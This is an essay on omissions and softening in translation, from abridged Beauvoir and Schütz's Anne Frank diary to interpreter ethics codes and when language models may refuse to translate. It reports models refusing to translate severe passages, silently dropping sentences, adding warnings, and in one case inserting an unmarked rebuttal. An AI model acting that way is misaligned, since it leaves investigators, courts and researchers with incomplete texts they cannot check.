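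The cuts look more like commercial abridgement than censorship. Knopf wanted a shorter book, and no government was involved. A censor's cuts also tend to cluster around particular subjects, whereas Bauer says Parshley often cut "willy-nilly". The wish for a shorter book doesn't explain why Parshley softened the text by adding the word "practically". He seems to have thought that Beauvoir had gone too far.

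Some twenty years after Simons's essay exposed the cuts, English-speaking readers still had to use Parshley's version, as Moi (2024) complains in *While We Wait*, first published in 2002. Knopf turned down scholars' appeals for a new translation, and a complete one did not appear until 2009 in Britain and 2010 in the United States. Bauer welcomes the restored pages but finds the new version so literal that it often obscures the argument. Its publisher controls the translation rights until 2047, so a rival translation is unlikely before then.

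### *Mein Kampf* before the war

In the first years of Hitler's rule, Americans who could not read German had only Houghton Mifflin's 1933 edition of *Mein Kampf*. Time magazine reported that they still could not read two-thirds of the book. The publisher had suppressed sections about Hitler's designs on central and eastern Europe, South America and the democracies in general.

Alan Cranston, a young journalist who later became a US senator, noticed the omissions because he had read the full text in German. Futility Closet's *The Full Story* (2017) recounts how he found the abridged translation in a New York bookshop in 1939 and was concerned that it left out Hitler's antisemitism and his ambition to dominate Europe. Both accounts mention the omission of this ambition, but *Time* does not list antisemitism among the suppressed subjects.

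A reader who trusted the 1933 edition could have taken Hitler for a nationalist concerned mainly with Germany. That mistake would have mattered a great deal to an American deciding whether events in Europe were a threat. It is unknown how many readers made it, and they had other evidence about Hitler from newspapers. But the book was especially valuable because it stated Hitler's intentions in his own words, and the publisher had removed those statements.

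Cranston and a friend responded with a 32-page tabloid version, which Cranston later recalled dictating from the German in about eight days. It cut Hitler's 270,000 words to 70,000. If *Time*'s two-thirds refers to the share of the text that was missing, the Houghton Mifflin edition kept about 90,000 words, so Cranston's version was shorter. It still probably gave a better idea of what Hitler wanted.

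Cranston's selection was also slanted. According to one of its headlines, Hitler's book had warned for 15 years of a scheme for world conquest. But the full title, recorded in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler's Own Book*, described the text as "condensed with critical comments and explanatory notes", so buyers could see that someone with a point to make had chosen the extracts.

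According to The Capitol Dome, a history magazine, Houghton Mifflin filed a copyright complaint on April 26, 1939, against Cranston's publisher, Noram, and two other companies. It had arranged for another firm, Reynal & Hitchcock, to publish a full translation, and it argued that Noram's edition would compete with that one and reduce its value. Houghton Mifflin won, but readers could still get the missing material because the full translation came out at almost the same time as Cranston's. Without the planned full translation, the same copyright law would have kept others from correcting the cut version.

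It is harder to tell whether the 1933 cuts were censorship than it is in Beauvoir's case. A publisher might shorten a 270,000-word book by a foreign politician just to save space. But cuts made only for that reason should fall fairly evenly across subjects, and *Time* describes cuts that removed Hitler's plans for other countries. This suggests that somebody chose the cuts for their content, but it does not show who did, or whether the aim was to protect Hitler, avoid offence or keep what seemed most relevant to Americans.

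### Anne Frank's diary in German

Anne Frank, a Jewish girl born in Germany, wrote her diary in Dutch while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam. Her father, Otto, was the only one of the family to survive. He asked an acquaintance, Anneliese Schütz, to translate the diary into German for an edition published in 1950. Schütz was a refugee journalist from Berlin whom the Nazis had deported to the Theresienstadt camp, according to *Anneliese Schütz*, a short biography from the Anne Frank House museum in Amsterdam.

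Sepp and Humblé (2025), in *Memória coletiva e tradução*, compare her translation with the Dutch. The table gives some of their examples in English.

| Dutch edition of 1947 | German edition of 1950 |
|---|---|
| "Hitler's Jewish laws" | "Hitler's laws" |
| "One Jewish law followed another" | "One dictatorial law followed another" |
| A rule of the hiding place allows all civilised languages, "so no German" | It allows all civilised languages, "but quietly!!!" |
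| Students must declare that they sympathise with the Germans | Students must accept the measures of "the occupying power" |
| No enmity in the world is greater than that between Germans and Jews | No enmity is greater than that between "these Germans" and the Jews |

These sentences omit few facts, but they make the victims and the persecutors less distinct. The effect is strongest in a passage that lists what Jews in Amsterdam could no longer do. In Dutch, Anne Frank starts nearly every sentence with the word "Jews", and words for "Jew" or "Jewish" occur 16 times. The German has only five because Schütz mostly wrote "they". The German keeps the bans on trams, cinemas and swimming but omits the order to attend Jewish schools. Without the repetition, German readers are reminded less often that the laws were aimed at Jews.

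Sepp and Humblé also find that, across the whole book, words built on the German root for "Jew" occur 75 times in Schütz's translation and 96 times in Mirjam Pressler's 1991 version. For "German", the counts are 65 and 94. These totals are weaker evidence than the single passage because Pressler translated a different edition of the diary, and a longer text would contain more of both words even if neither translator had softened anything.

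Schütz also made the family seem milder. Anne Frank writes that she clings to her father because only he keeps alive her last remnant of family feeling, but the German translation drops "last remnant". It also changes a "discussion" in the hiding place to "table talk" and omits an exclamation about how barbaric the quarrels are. A reader would get the impression that Anne was gentler and her household happier.

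Schütz later explained the changes by saying she had always told herself that a book meant for sale in Germany should not contain abuse of the Germans. Otto Frank, who had agreed to the word "these", defended it by saying that his daughter did not judge all Germans alike and that the family had had good German friends. Simone Schroth, a scholar whom Sepp and Humblé cite, replies that nothing in the original supports the distinction and that the added word reverses the meaning.

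A translation should convey what the author wrote, and Anne Frank had written "Germans", even if Otto Frank may well have been right about his daughter's opinions. A German reader in 1950 could conclude that even a victim blamed only certain Germans, a comfortable belief at the time. The Anne Frank Fonds, the Basel foundation that Otto Frank set up, adds that Schütz obscured the family's German origins. Readers might therefore not have realised that the Franks were hiding from their own countrymen.

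Public criticism came in 1959, in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and in a letter to a Dutch newspaper. By then, many more people had read the translation. The first printing was 4,600 copies, but a 1955 paperback had an initial print run of 50,000, according to the Anne Frank House. An editor had corrected many errors for the paperback.

An expert who compared the texts for a libel case in Lübeck reported in 1960 that the diary's translation was correct on the whole and that its errors did not affect the understanding of the book. But her task was to establish whether the diary was authentic, and a translation of an authentic diary can still soften its picture of the Germans.

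The differences between editions also helped people who wanted to discredit the diary. In 1978, the French Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson counted 169 entries in the Dutch book and 175 in the German, and presented such mismatches as signs of fraud. But Schütz had worked from a typescript that the Dutch publisher later cut, so her version contained some material that the Dutch book lacked. Readers who know of such differences but not the reasons for them may start to doubt the parts that are accurate.

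The softening may also have spread to another language. Ilse Losa, who published the first Portuguese translation in 1958, said she had used both the Dutch and the German texts. Sepp and Humblé think she relied on Schütz's German text. If so, Portuguese readers inherited changes Schütz had made for the German market.

Schütz said her motive was commercial, so the narrow definition of censorship does not cover the West German edition. In East Germany, the state controlled publication, and the diary needed a favourable official assessment before it could appear. One assessor recommended it as a document of humanity and noted that the Red Army had freed Otto Frank from Auschwitz, which the publisher then printed on the cover flap. The East German state and the West German market both favoured a diary about humanity in general over one about what Germans had done to Jews.

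### Judging Facebook posts in translation

We have no measurements of what readers of these books believed, but an experiment can measure belief by giving different people different versions of the same text. Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025) did roughly this with posts that Facebook had to judge. Leaked company documents showed that Facebook put some borderline posts through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could decide whether to remove them.

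The researchers showed four Mandarin posts from the leak to native speakers in Taiwan, and Facebook's own machine translations of those posts to people in the United States. Both groups also saw five harmless posts, such as a birthday greeting. Participants said whether each post broke rules against hate speech, violent content, nudity or sexual solicitation.

| What the post meant, according to the researchers | Machine translation | Version that more people judged to break the rules |
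|---|---|---|
| "You go die" | "Monkey" | Mandarin |
| "Devious woman" | "thief" | Mandarin |
| A Taiwanese performance troupe are hooligans when they take their clothes off | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | Mandarin, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| "Dead Chung's fans" | "Die loyal fans" | English |

The first post is the closest to an omission. The translation replaces the wish for someone's death with a single harmless word, so a reviewer has no reason to suspect a mistake. The last post has the opposite error. The English looks like a threat, but the Mandarin characters also form the everyday phrase for die-hard fans, which may be why people in Taiwan objected less to the post.

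The results cannot show how much of the difference came from the translation, because the two groups lived in different countries and may have had different ideas of what is offensive. Lien and Vishwanath had prepared accurate English versions of the posts but did not show them to anyone. Having a third group, made up of Americans, read those versions would have separated the effect of bad translation from the effect of culture.

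The researchers' data cleaning may also have affected the outcome. They excluded anyone who objected to two or more of the harmless posts, reasonably assuming that such people were not paying attention. This removed 99 of 274 participants from the English survey, leaving 175, but only 12 of 100 from the Mandarin one, leaving 88. Some of those excluded may simply have been quick to object, and losing more of them from the English group would make the translations seem less offensive.

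Even so, few reviewers would probably find a death wish in "Monkey". The study is good evidence that mistranslation can change a decision about a post, but weak evidence about how often it does. It also examined mistranslation by a conventional system, not filtering. A safety filter would probably cause errors in the same direction as the error in the first post, because it removes the offensive part.

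### Counting wars from translated reports

Political scientists track violence around the world by using software to classify the events described in large numbers of reports. Much of the material is in languages the researchers don't read, so they often translate it by machine first. A program then processes the translations, and people see only the resulting event counts.

Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in the Details*, tested how translation affects this work. They took 11,326 sentences from United Nations Security Council documents on human rights, terrorism and the protection of civilians. Professional translators had already produced matching versions in English, Spanish and Arabic. Human coders had marked which sentences described conflict or cooperation, and whether it was verbal or physical. The researchers then machine-translated the sentences with four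 tools, including Google Translate and DeepL, and trained ConfliBERT, a language model specialised in political conflict, to sort the sentences in each version.

The software often did slightly better on machine translations than on professional text. For acts of physical conflict in English, the best F1 score was 0.908 on sentences machine-translated from Spanish, compared with 0.890 on the professional English text. In Arabic, the corresponding scores were 0.885 and 0.863. When the software only had to decide whether a sentence was relevant, which is a simpler job, it did slightly better on the professional English text, scoring 0.929 compared with 0.927.

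The likely reason is that machine translation makes the language simpler. Every tool used a smaller vocabulary than the professional translators did. Machine translation into English and Arabic also lowered the share of words in each sentence that fell outside the 5,000 most common ones, though translation into Spanish did not. This share was more useful for predicting how confident the software would be about a sentence than the number of verbs or the complexity of the grammar.

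Simpler sentences are easier to sort, but the rare words they leave out may be the ones an expert needs. A specific term for a weapon or a kind of militia might become "arms" or "group" without changing the category of the event, so the count would be correct but the detail would be lost. Similarly, the quality scores did not reflect Gemini's missing sentences, so a translation could score well despite a serious loss.

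The study may overstate the improvement. For each language, the researchers compared the professional text with the best of several machine translations, which gave machine translation more chances to come first. Most of the tools had also probably been trained on UN documents. The study did not include general language models such as Gemini or ChatGPT, so it provides no direct evidence about refusals or safety filters.

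Filters could do more damage to conflict data than simplification does, because they remove whole sentences, mostly violent ones. Suppose reports from a country describe 100 killings every month, and a translation model blocks the sentences about 20 of them, so a researcher counts 80. If the provider then releases a model that blocks only 2%, the count rises to 98, and killings appear to have increased by about 22% although the actual number hasn't changed. Comparisons between countries could also be wrong if the filter is stricter with one language than with another.

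A steady loss would do less harm, since a count that is always 20% too low could still be used to study trends. But researchers can't rely on the loss being steady, because Google ties its filter versions to its model versions, and refusals have changed without announcement. Analysts who read the translated statements themselves face a subtler problem, because changes like the ones the GDELT Project describes, such as a more respectful name for Biden, alter the tone without changing the number of events.

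### Testing the effect of a missing passage

Neither experiment measured what people believe after a filter has removed part of a text. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could run witness statements through a current model, record which sentences it blocks or softens, and then randomly assign readers who don't know the source language to one of four English versions:

1. a complete translation by a professional;
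2. the same translation without the blocked sentences;
3. the same translation with the softened sentences in place of the accurate ones;
4. the same translation without an equal number of harmless sentences.

The fourth version is a control. If readers of the second and fourth versions gave the same answers, the cause would be the shorter text and not the loss of violent content.

Readers would then estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely it is that the soldiers killed someone, that they raped anyone and that the witness was in danger. The distortion for each question is the average answer from readers of a cut version minus the average from readers of the complete one. If answers have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, about 36 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Detecting a small effect would require many more readers. The test would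 also need several statements, since a single one could give an unusual result.

To learn how far people rely on a translation, researchers could also ask them whether they think it is complete and whether they would act on it or ask for an interpreter first. The calculation for the witness statement suggests that much of the harm comes from readers believing the translation is complete, so those who suspect a gap should be less misled than those who don't.

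A study would do well to include asylum officers and lawyers, who read such statements for a living. They may notice that a story skips from a street to a school without explaining why the family left. But they may also be more confident in their reading, which would make an unnoticed gap worse.

Such an error could do the most harm in courts and asylum offices. In tests on Swiss court rulings, models sometimes refused to translate severe passages, and Gemini failed on a girl's one-sentence report of an assault. These were tests of models, not cases in which a court reached a wrong decision. But if an official read the eight-sentence version of the witness statement and the witness later described the shooting at a hearing, the most serious part of the story would seem new to the official. The witness might then have to explain why it was missing, despite having reported it from the beginning.

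## What fidelity requires of human translators and interpreters

A court interpreter who left the shooting and the rapes out of the witness's statement would break the profession's rules, and a judge who found out could demand an explanation. Interpreters, who work with speech, and translators, who work with writing, set out their duties in codes of ethics. Most codes in force predate today's language models, but they show what people have long expected of anyone who translates for them.

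### Four codes compared

The International Federation of Translators adopted *La Charte du traducteur* (1963) at a congress in Dubrovnik and amended it in 1994. The charter inspired many national associations to draft their own codes, according to *How can we improve the codes of ethics for translators?* (2020), though some practitioners and scholars question the value of such codes.

The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) applies to AUSIT members, and many Australian agencies require non-members to follow it too. AUSIT began reviewing the code in August 2025.

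The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* contains the short list of standards that US federal courts set for their contract interpreters. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) publishes 32 standards for interpreters in hospitals and clinics in its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005). Before adopting them, NCIHC surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people, and a large majority supported each standard.

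| Code | Omission | Offensive language | Impartiality | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | Render the idea and form of the original exactly | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| AUSIT | Omit, add and alter nothing | Do not soften or strengthen it | Show no bias and give no opinions | Admit and promptly correct them |
| US federal courts | Omit, add and alter nothing, and do not explain | Keep the speaker's level of language | Avoid even the appearance of bias | Correct any found during the proceeding |
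| NCIHC | Omit, add and substitute nothing | Repeat even rude remarks | Keep personal judgements out of words, tone and body language | Correct them, as soon as possible for an important word |

FIT's charter has the most gaps, perhaps because much of it concerns copyright and pay for published work, where the translator isn't mediating between opposing parties. FIT calls fidelity both a moral and a legal duty but distinguishes it from literal translation. A faithful translator may adapt a work so that readers in another country can feel its atmosphere and deeper meaning.

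State courts in the US have more detailed rules on offensive language. Under the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, which states can adopt, interpreters should interpret every statement, even an obscene or incoherent one. Indiana Courts forbid interpreters to "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit" anything. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) gives the example of a defendant who shouts obscenities at a witness. The interpreter must put the whole outburst into English, even though doing so will hurt the defence.

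The federal ban on explanation is also strict. An interpreter who translated every word and then added a helpful remark would break it. So would a model that translates a passage in full and appends a warning, as Gemma 4 sometimes did in the Swiss court tests.

Interpreters sometimes have to speak for themselves, and the codes are designed so that listeners can tell when they do. Under AUSIT's rules, an interpreter speaks in the first person, so when a witness says "I was afraid", the interpreter also says "I was afraid". In NCIHC's example, an interpreter who needs to ask something in a clinic begins, "I, the interpreter, did not understand". The model in the GDELT Project's example added a rebuttal to a Russian government claim without marking the rebuttal as its own.

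### Decline, but do not alter

The four codes come close to sharing one rule, that a practitioner may decline or withdraw from an assignment but may not quietly alter the message. This rule fits the AUSIT code best. Members whose beliefs would make it hard to stay impartial must turn the work down or offer to withdraw. Once they accept an assignment, they must finish it unless they have ethical reasons not to. Under the code, they are also not responsible for what their clients say or write, which removes one motive for softening it.

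Healthcare interpreters may also withdraw, but NCIHC ties this to conflicts of interest, such as interpreting for a close friend, and does not list distaste for a patient's language as a reason. NCIHC's *Supplements*, the guidance to a draft revision of the code, requires interpreters to continue when nobody else is available, because the patient's need to communicate comes before the interpreter's comfort.

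Court interpreters have even less freedom to leave. If they doubt they can do the job competently, they must tell the judge. The *Model Code* gives the example of an interpreter who has survived a sexual assault and may wish to be excused from similar cases. In Nevada, interpreters disclose any bias and the court decides whether to replace them.

FIT's charter supports only part of the rule. It requires translators to refuse to give a text an interpretation they disapprove of, and to turn down subjects beyond their competence. It doesn't give them a general right to withdraw on grounds of conscience, and it doesn't require them to disclose that they have adapted a work.

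The duty not to alter the message is therefore firmer than the right to decline. A practical reason is that everyone in the room knows they need another interpreter when one withdraws, but nobody who relies on the interpretation knows that anything needs fixing if a sentence is dropped.

The best-known exception is for healthcare interpreters, who may speak out to protect someone from serious harm, for instance when a doctor has overlooked a patient's life-threatening allergy, and may report patterns of disrespect to a supervisor. NCIHC's draft guidance makes advocacy a last resort. An interpreter who worries that two blood thinners could be dangerous together first asks the doctor whether the combination is safe, and interprets the question for the patient. The interpreter should intervene directly only if nobody else will prevent imminent harm. AUSIT, by contrast, bars its members from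 advocacy while they are interpreting or translating.

This latitude lets interpreters add information, openly and in their own voice, but not remove any. Under the same guidance, they should not omit or distort a message because it offends them.

A few exceptions permit changes to the message itself. According to the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2024), conference interpreters, unlike court interpreters, "often make necessary adjustments to the speech". The guide doesn't define a necessary adjustment. Nevada's courts may also allow exceptions to their code if effective communication requires them, but in those cases the judge knows that the interpreter is departing from the code.

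Professional bodies are moving away from fixed rules. The British institute ITI (2025) reports that people it consulted on its new code wanted more emphasis on professional judgement. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* tells interpreters to choose the action most likely to lead to a good outcome. The draft still bans omitting ideas, so the flexibility seems to concern when to interrupt, explain or step in, although the focus on outcomes could in principle justify a merciful omission.

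Viezzi, in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, calls rules on accuracy "inherently fuzzy". The *Model Code* shows why, since it requires interpreters to preserve every element of information but also to avoid word-for-word versions that distort the meaning. Two good interpreters could disagree about how to render an idiom, but they could hardly disagree about whether to render "The officer shot him in front of me" at all.

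### The rule in hard cases

Suppose a witness to an assault testifies that the attacker shouted a racist slur. The word may be the best evidence of a racist motive, and an interpreter who says "he insulted him" withholds it from the jury. The *Model Code* doesn't mention slurs, but its rule on obscene statements and Indiana's ban on toning down what was said clearly imply that the interpreter should use an equally offensive word. Slurs seldom match exactly across languages, so the interpreter may need the judge's permission to explain that the closest equivalent is milder or harsher. An interpreter who can't bear to say the word can ask to be excused, preferably before the trial.

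A translator working on the same testimony in writing has the further option of objecting to a word without changing it. AUSIT requires translators to point out discriminatory language to the client, except where the client needs an exact reproduction of the source.

If a patient tells a doctor, "When I get home I'm going to kill my brother", fidelity and safety both require the interpreter to repeat the threat, so that the doctor can act on it. Softening it to "I'm very angry with my brother" would put the brother in danger. NCIHC also has interpreters tell everyone at the start that they will interpret everything, so the patient has been warned.

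A threat that the patient makes to the interpreter alone, in the waiting room, is harder to handle because the interpreter also has a duty to keep confidences. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association (CHIA, 2017) states that interpreters who learn of suicidal or homicidal intent, abuse or domestic violence have a moral, if not legal, obligation to inform the provider. The *Model Code* has a similar rule for courts, under which the interpreter reports imminent harm to a judicial authority who is not involved in the case. AUSIT permits disclosure when the client agrees or the law requires it. None of these rules has the interpreter protect people by changing what the speaker said.

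Some owners of a text don't want it translated. *Indigenous Languages Court Interpreter Training & Certification Program*, a handout on training in New Mexico, notes that Pueblo languages are unwritten and "not to be shared outside of their community". A museum might want an English version of a ceremonial song from such a community. FIT requires the translator to get permission from the author or from the user of the translation. An old song may have no known author, and the museum is the user, so the translator could satisfy this clause without asking the community. The codes give little help in deciding whether a text should be translated, because they mostly cover how to translate it.

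A translator who sides with the community can decline the job. If the translator instead accepted it, left out the most sacred verses and presented the rest as the whole song, this would respect the community's wishes but deceive the museum and its visitors. If the community agrees to release part of the song, the English version can state that the community has withheld other verses. Some communities might object even to that statement, because it reveals that the verses exist, and the translator would then have to refuse the job.

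Almost everyone accepts cuts in a children's edition. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, Gulliver puts out a palace fire by urinating on it, and a publisher may not want that scene in a translation for six-year-olds. AUSIT's code requires translators to find out the purpose of a translation and deliver one that suits it, but it also requires them to omit nothing, and it doesn't rank these duties. The publisher can avoid the conflict by labelling the book as abridged or retold for children, so that parents know what they are buying. The same text under a cover that promised Swift's complete novel would mislead them, even if it suited their children.

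### Three theories that loosen fidelity

The codes assume that a translator can pass on a message without becoming part of it. The chapter *Translation Rules Are Ethical Decisions* describes the ideal translator of this tradition as an "invisible linguistic figure" with no time, place or self. Many scholars think no such person could exist.

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and theorist, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995). English-language publishers and reviewers praise a translation when it reads as though the author had written it in English. Venuti calls this an illusion because fluent prose hides the translator's many choices, and often what was foreign about the work, by fitting it to the values of the readers' own culture. He wants translators to become visible, for example by using wording that reminds readers they are reading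 a translation.

Even if Venuti is right that no translation is neutral, his criticism still applies to undisclosed cuts. He objects that readers can't see what the translator has done, and an undisclosed cut is about the least visible change a translator can make. Howard Parshley's unmarked cuts to *The Second Sex* are a good example.

Purpose-based theories are a more serious challenge. The German scholar Hans Vermeer developed skopos theory, named after the Greek word for purpose, from the late 1970s. It holds that the purpose of a translation in its new setting determines how to translate. The translation must first make sense to its readers in their situation. It must also have some connection with the source, but the purpose determines how close. An advertisement may need new jokes, while a contract may need every clause in the original order. On this view, the children's *Gulliver*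 can be a good translation.

Skopos theory, which judges a translation by how well it serves its purpose, does not by itself clearly rule out secret cuts. Anneliese Schütz wanted Anne Frank's diary to sell in Germany, and removing insults to Germans served that purpose. A censor also has a purpose, so critics have complained that the theory lets the end justify the means.

Christiane Nord, another German scholar, accepted that purpose should guide translation but added a limit, which she called loyalty. Unlike fidelity, which is a relation between two texts, loyalty is a relation between people, and the translator owes it to the author, the client and the readers. *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (1997) argues that a translation's purpose must be compatible with the author's intentions, and that translators must not deceive readers about what they have done. If they depart from what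 readers in the target culture expect of a translation, they should say so.

The earlier cases are easier to judge by loyalty than by literal fidelity or purpose. Joseph Esherick's Chinese publisher cut parts of a family history but admitted in the preface that the text had changed. Both Esherick and his readers therefore knew about the changes, although readers couldn't tell from the general statement what was missing. Schütz's translation fails the test, even though Otto Frank agreed to one of the changes, because German readers weren't told that she had softened the book. Even an author's own consent wouldn't be enough, because the translator owes readers honesty too.

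Nord's test depends on what readers expect, which can be hard to establish. Nobody could list every choice in a 300-page translation, and readers of a poem expect more freedom than readers of a police statement. The word "practically", which Parshley added to one of Beauvoir's claims, might pass as a matter of style even among people who care about honesty. Missing sentences are much easier to judge. Someone reading a plain translation of a witness statement expects all of it, so although all three theories allow an open abridgement, none gives a reason to hide one.

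### What carries over to a model

Translators and interpreters have a duty of fidelity largely because the people who depend on them can't check their work. NCIHC says the aim of accuracy is to let each party know precisely what the other has said. That aim is the same whether a person or a machine translates. An investigator who can't read Tigrinya relies on a model at least as heavily as on an interpreter, and an unmarked gap misleads the investigator in the same way. The ban on undisclosed changes therefore applies to machine translation too.

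The right to decline applies less easily to machine translation, because it partly protects the practitioner. An interpreter who has survived sexual assault may ask to leave a rape case because hearing the testimony would hurt her and might impair her work. A company that trains a model to refuse to translate the same testimony needs another justification, such as preventing harm to other people. Human interpreters can also withdraw because a colleague can take over. If every available translation tool runs on the same model, a refusal may leave the reader with no alternative.

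Machine translation also lacks the accountability that human interpreters have. AUSIT investigates complaints against its members, and Nevada's courts can remove an interpreter from their list. AUSIT interpreters vouch for the accuracy of their work and explain their choices when asked. A lawyer can ask such an interpreter whether the witness said anything else. A model's answer to that question gives much weaker assurance, because models are poor at noticing omissions and their explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. A model also doesn't go back and correct a finished document unless someone has built a program to make it do so.

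On its *Resources* page, FIT opposes replacing human interpreters with "unsupervised, unrevised machine interpreting and translation" because of the risk of error. FIT has an interest in this position because it represents more than 65,000 practitioners whose jobs are at stake, but the gaps in accountability are real.

One of AUSIT's existing rules suggests how to fill some of these gaps. A translator who subcontracts work remains responsible for the result unless the parties have expressly agreed otherwise. An agency that sends a statement to a model could accept the same responsibility, which would give the client someone to question. The agency would check the logs, have a person translate whatever the model blocked, and tell the client about any passage still missing.

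## When a model may refuse to translate

The usual reason for a model to refuse to translate a text is that the translation could help somebody do harm. This reason is weak for most texts, but for a few it is strong enough to justify refusing almost everyone who asks.

### The argument for a permissive rule

The argument for translating nearly everything has four premises.

1. The user already has the text.
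2. Translating words is closer to mentioning them than to using them. Someone who translates a threat hasn't threatened anybody.
3. A translation therefore adds little to the harm that the source text could already do.
4. A refusal does some harm, because a person who needs the text has to go without it.

If all of this is true, a model should translate unless there is specific reason to expect serious harm. OpenAI (2025) reasons similarly in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. It argues that transforming a text adds minimal risk if the user already has it, that many simpler tools can translate, and that people often have legitimate reasons to process sensitive text, such as content moderation.

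A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. For a given kind of text, let *p* be the share of requests that come from people who would misuse the translation. Let *u* be the amount by which the translation raises such a person's chance of causing harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *c* the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing everyone does more good than harm only if

*p* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

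If *c* is 1 and one request in 1,000 is malicious, the right-hand side is about 1. Translating a violent war memoir might raise the chance of a harm of size 1,000 by one in 10,000, so the left-hand side would be 0.0001. Translating instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands might raise the chance of a harm of size 10 million by one in 100, so the left-hand side would be 100. These numbers are made up, but real ones would have to be very different to reverse either result. The permissive argument works when *u* is close to zero but fails when *u* is appreciable and *H* is enormous.

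### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Quoting somebody is also a kind of mention. If a police officer asks for a letter that threatens to burn down a house to be translated into English, the translation reports the threat as a quotation would, though usually without quotation marks.

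Software often confuses using words with mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, with replies that challenge hateful or false statements online, known as counterspeech. Such replies often repeat the words they object to. One begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Across the study's 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, the longest run of words shared by both averaged more than three words.

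They first asked language models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 7% and 8% of the replies, but it also mistook a fifth of the hateful statements and half of the false ones for mentions. Its average error rate was therefore slightly higher than GPT-4's for hate speech and about twice as high for misinformation.

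The researchers then had the models, along with some widely used classifiers, look for hate speech directly.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |

The margins of error in the first column range from about 5 to 10 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring systems is uncertain. For hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it had misjudged whether they were use or mention, and 4.5% when it had judged this correctly. Confusing use with mention may therefore cause many of the false alarms, though some replies may be hard to classify in both respects. Prompts that explained the distinction significantly reduced the errors.

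These models are now old, but the confusion seems to persist, since the 2026 study of firearm violence reported refusals to translate interviews containing racial slurs.

Translation is probably harder for a filter to judge than counterspeech, because a reply to hate speech usually contains signs of disapproval, such as "is inaccurate", while a translated sentence from a threatening letter contains none. Only the instruction to translate or the rest of the document shows that the model is relaying someone else's threat, and an output filter that scores only the target text has access to neither.

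The distinction between using words and quoting them also has limits as a defence of translation. A person who quotes a threat doesn't threaten anyone, but accurate instructions for a weapon work for whoever reads them, even when they are quoted. Slurs fall in between, because a quoted slur can still hurt the people who hear it, although much less than one aimed at them.

### Where the premises fail

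A person who has a weapons manual in Russian but can't read Russian doesn't have access to the information in it. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to a group of tasks that includes formatting, paraphrasing and correcting grammar. Users who ask for those tasks can normally read the text they submit, so they learn little from the result, but a user who can't read the original may learn everything in it from a translation.

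This weakens the first premise but strengthens the fourth. The investigator with a statement in Tigrinya needs a translation because she can't use the page without one. Translation can do more good and more harm than other transformation tasks, and the balance depends on what the text contains. A victim's account gives a reader no new ability to hurt people, but a technical procedure might, unless it is already easy to find in the user's own language.

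Threats are a problem for the second premise. Suppose a man wants to translate "I know where you live" into Spanish so that he can send it to his former wife. He is using the words, and the translation helps him deliver them. Now suppose that she receives the Spanish message, can't read it well and asks for it in English. A filter that scores only the words might block both requests. Refusing her is much worse, because she may be in danger and the man can use a dictionary.

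OpenAI's approach to unclear requests suits this case fairly well. The model should refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, even if it would give others the same information. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions and help, and it should never question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This policy will let some threats through, but a model that refused to translate any threat would fail the recipients and any police officer or lawyer trying to help them.

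The law can also override the argument that the user already has the text. Many countries make it a crime to possess or copy sexual material involving children, though they differ on whether this covers written text or only images. Some ban the distribution of certain political propaganda. Copyright can restrict translation too, since a translator generally needs permission to publish a translation of a protected book. OpenAI has its models follow applicable local law and assume that users have the right to submit their material.

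The availability of other translation tools doesn't help much in deciding whether a model should refuse. If a user can easily get the translation elsewhere, refusing prevents little harm, but it also does little harm to an honest user. Someone who wants to misuse a text will notice a refusal and try another tool, but a historian whose pipeline silently drops a sentence won't know to do so.

### OpenAI's rule on text the user supplies

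OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 divides content that a model should not freely produce into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Writing it on request | Translating the user's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for weapons or drugs, private data | No, even for history or information | Allowed, within limits |
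| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, extremist or hateful material | Only in suitable contexts, such as history or news | Allowed, within limits |

OpenAI treats disallowed content the same in every language, so the model may not avoid these rules by writing it in another language. But the model should comply with "limited requests" to translate, summarise or otherwise transform restricted and sensitive material that the user supplies.

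The main condition is that the output must come only from what the user provided. The model may not fill in missing parts of disallowed content, make dangerous details more precise or correct instructions meant for a harmful or illicit purpose. Fidelity also forbids a translator to improve the source. The model also may not use a title or link to fetch disallowed text, so a researcher who wants an extremist leaflet translated has to paste it in. Even for a good purpose such as research, the model may not add disallowed material of its own. Some people present harmful requests as translation jobs, which gives companies a reason to keep such an exception narrow.

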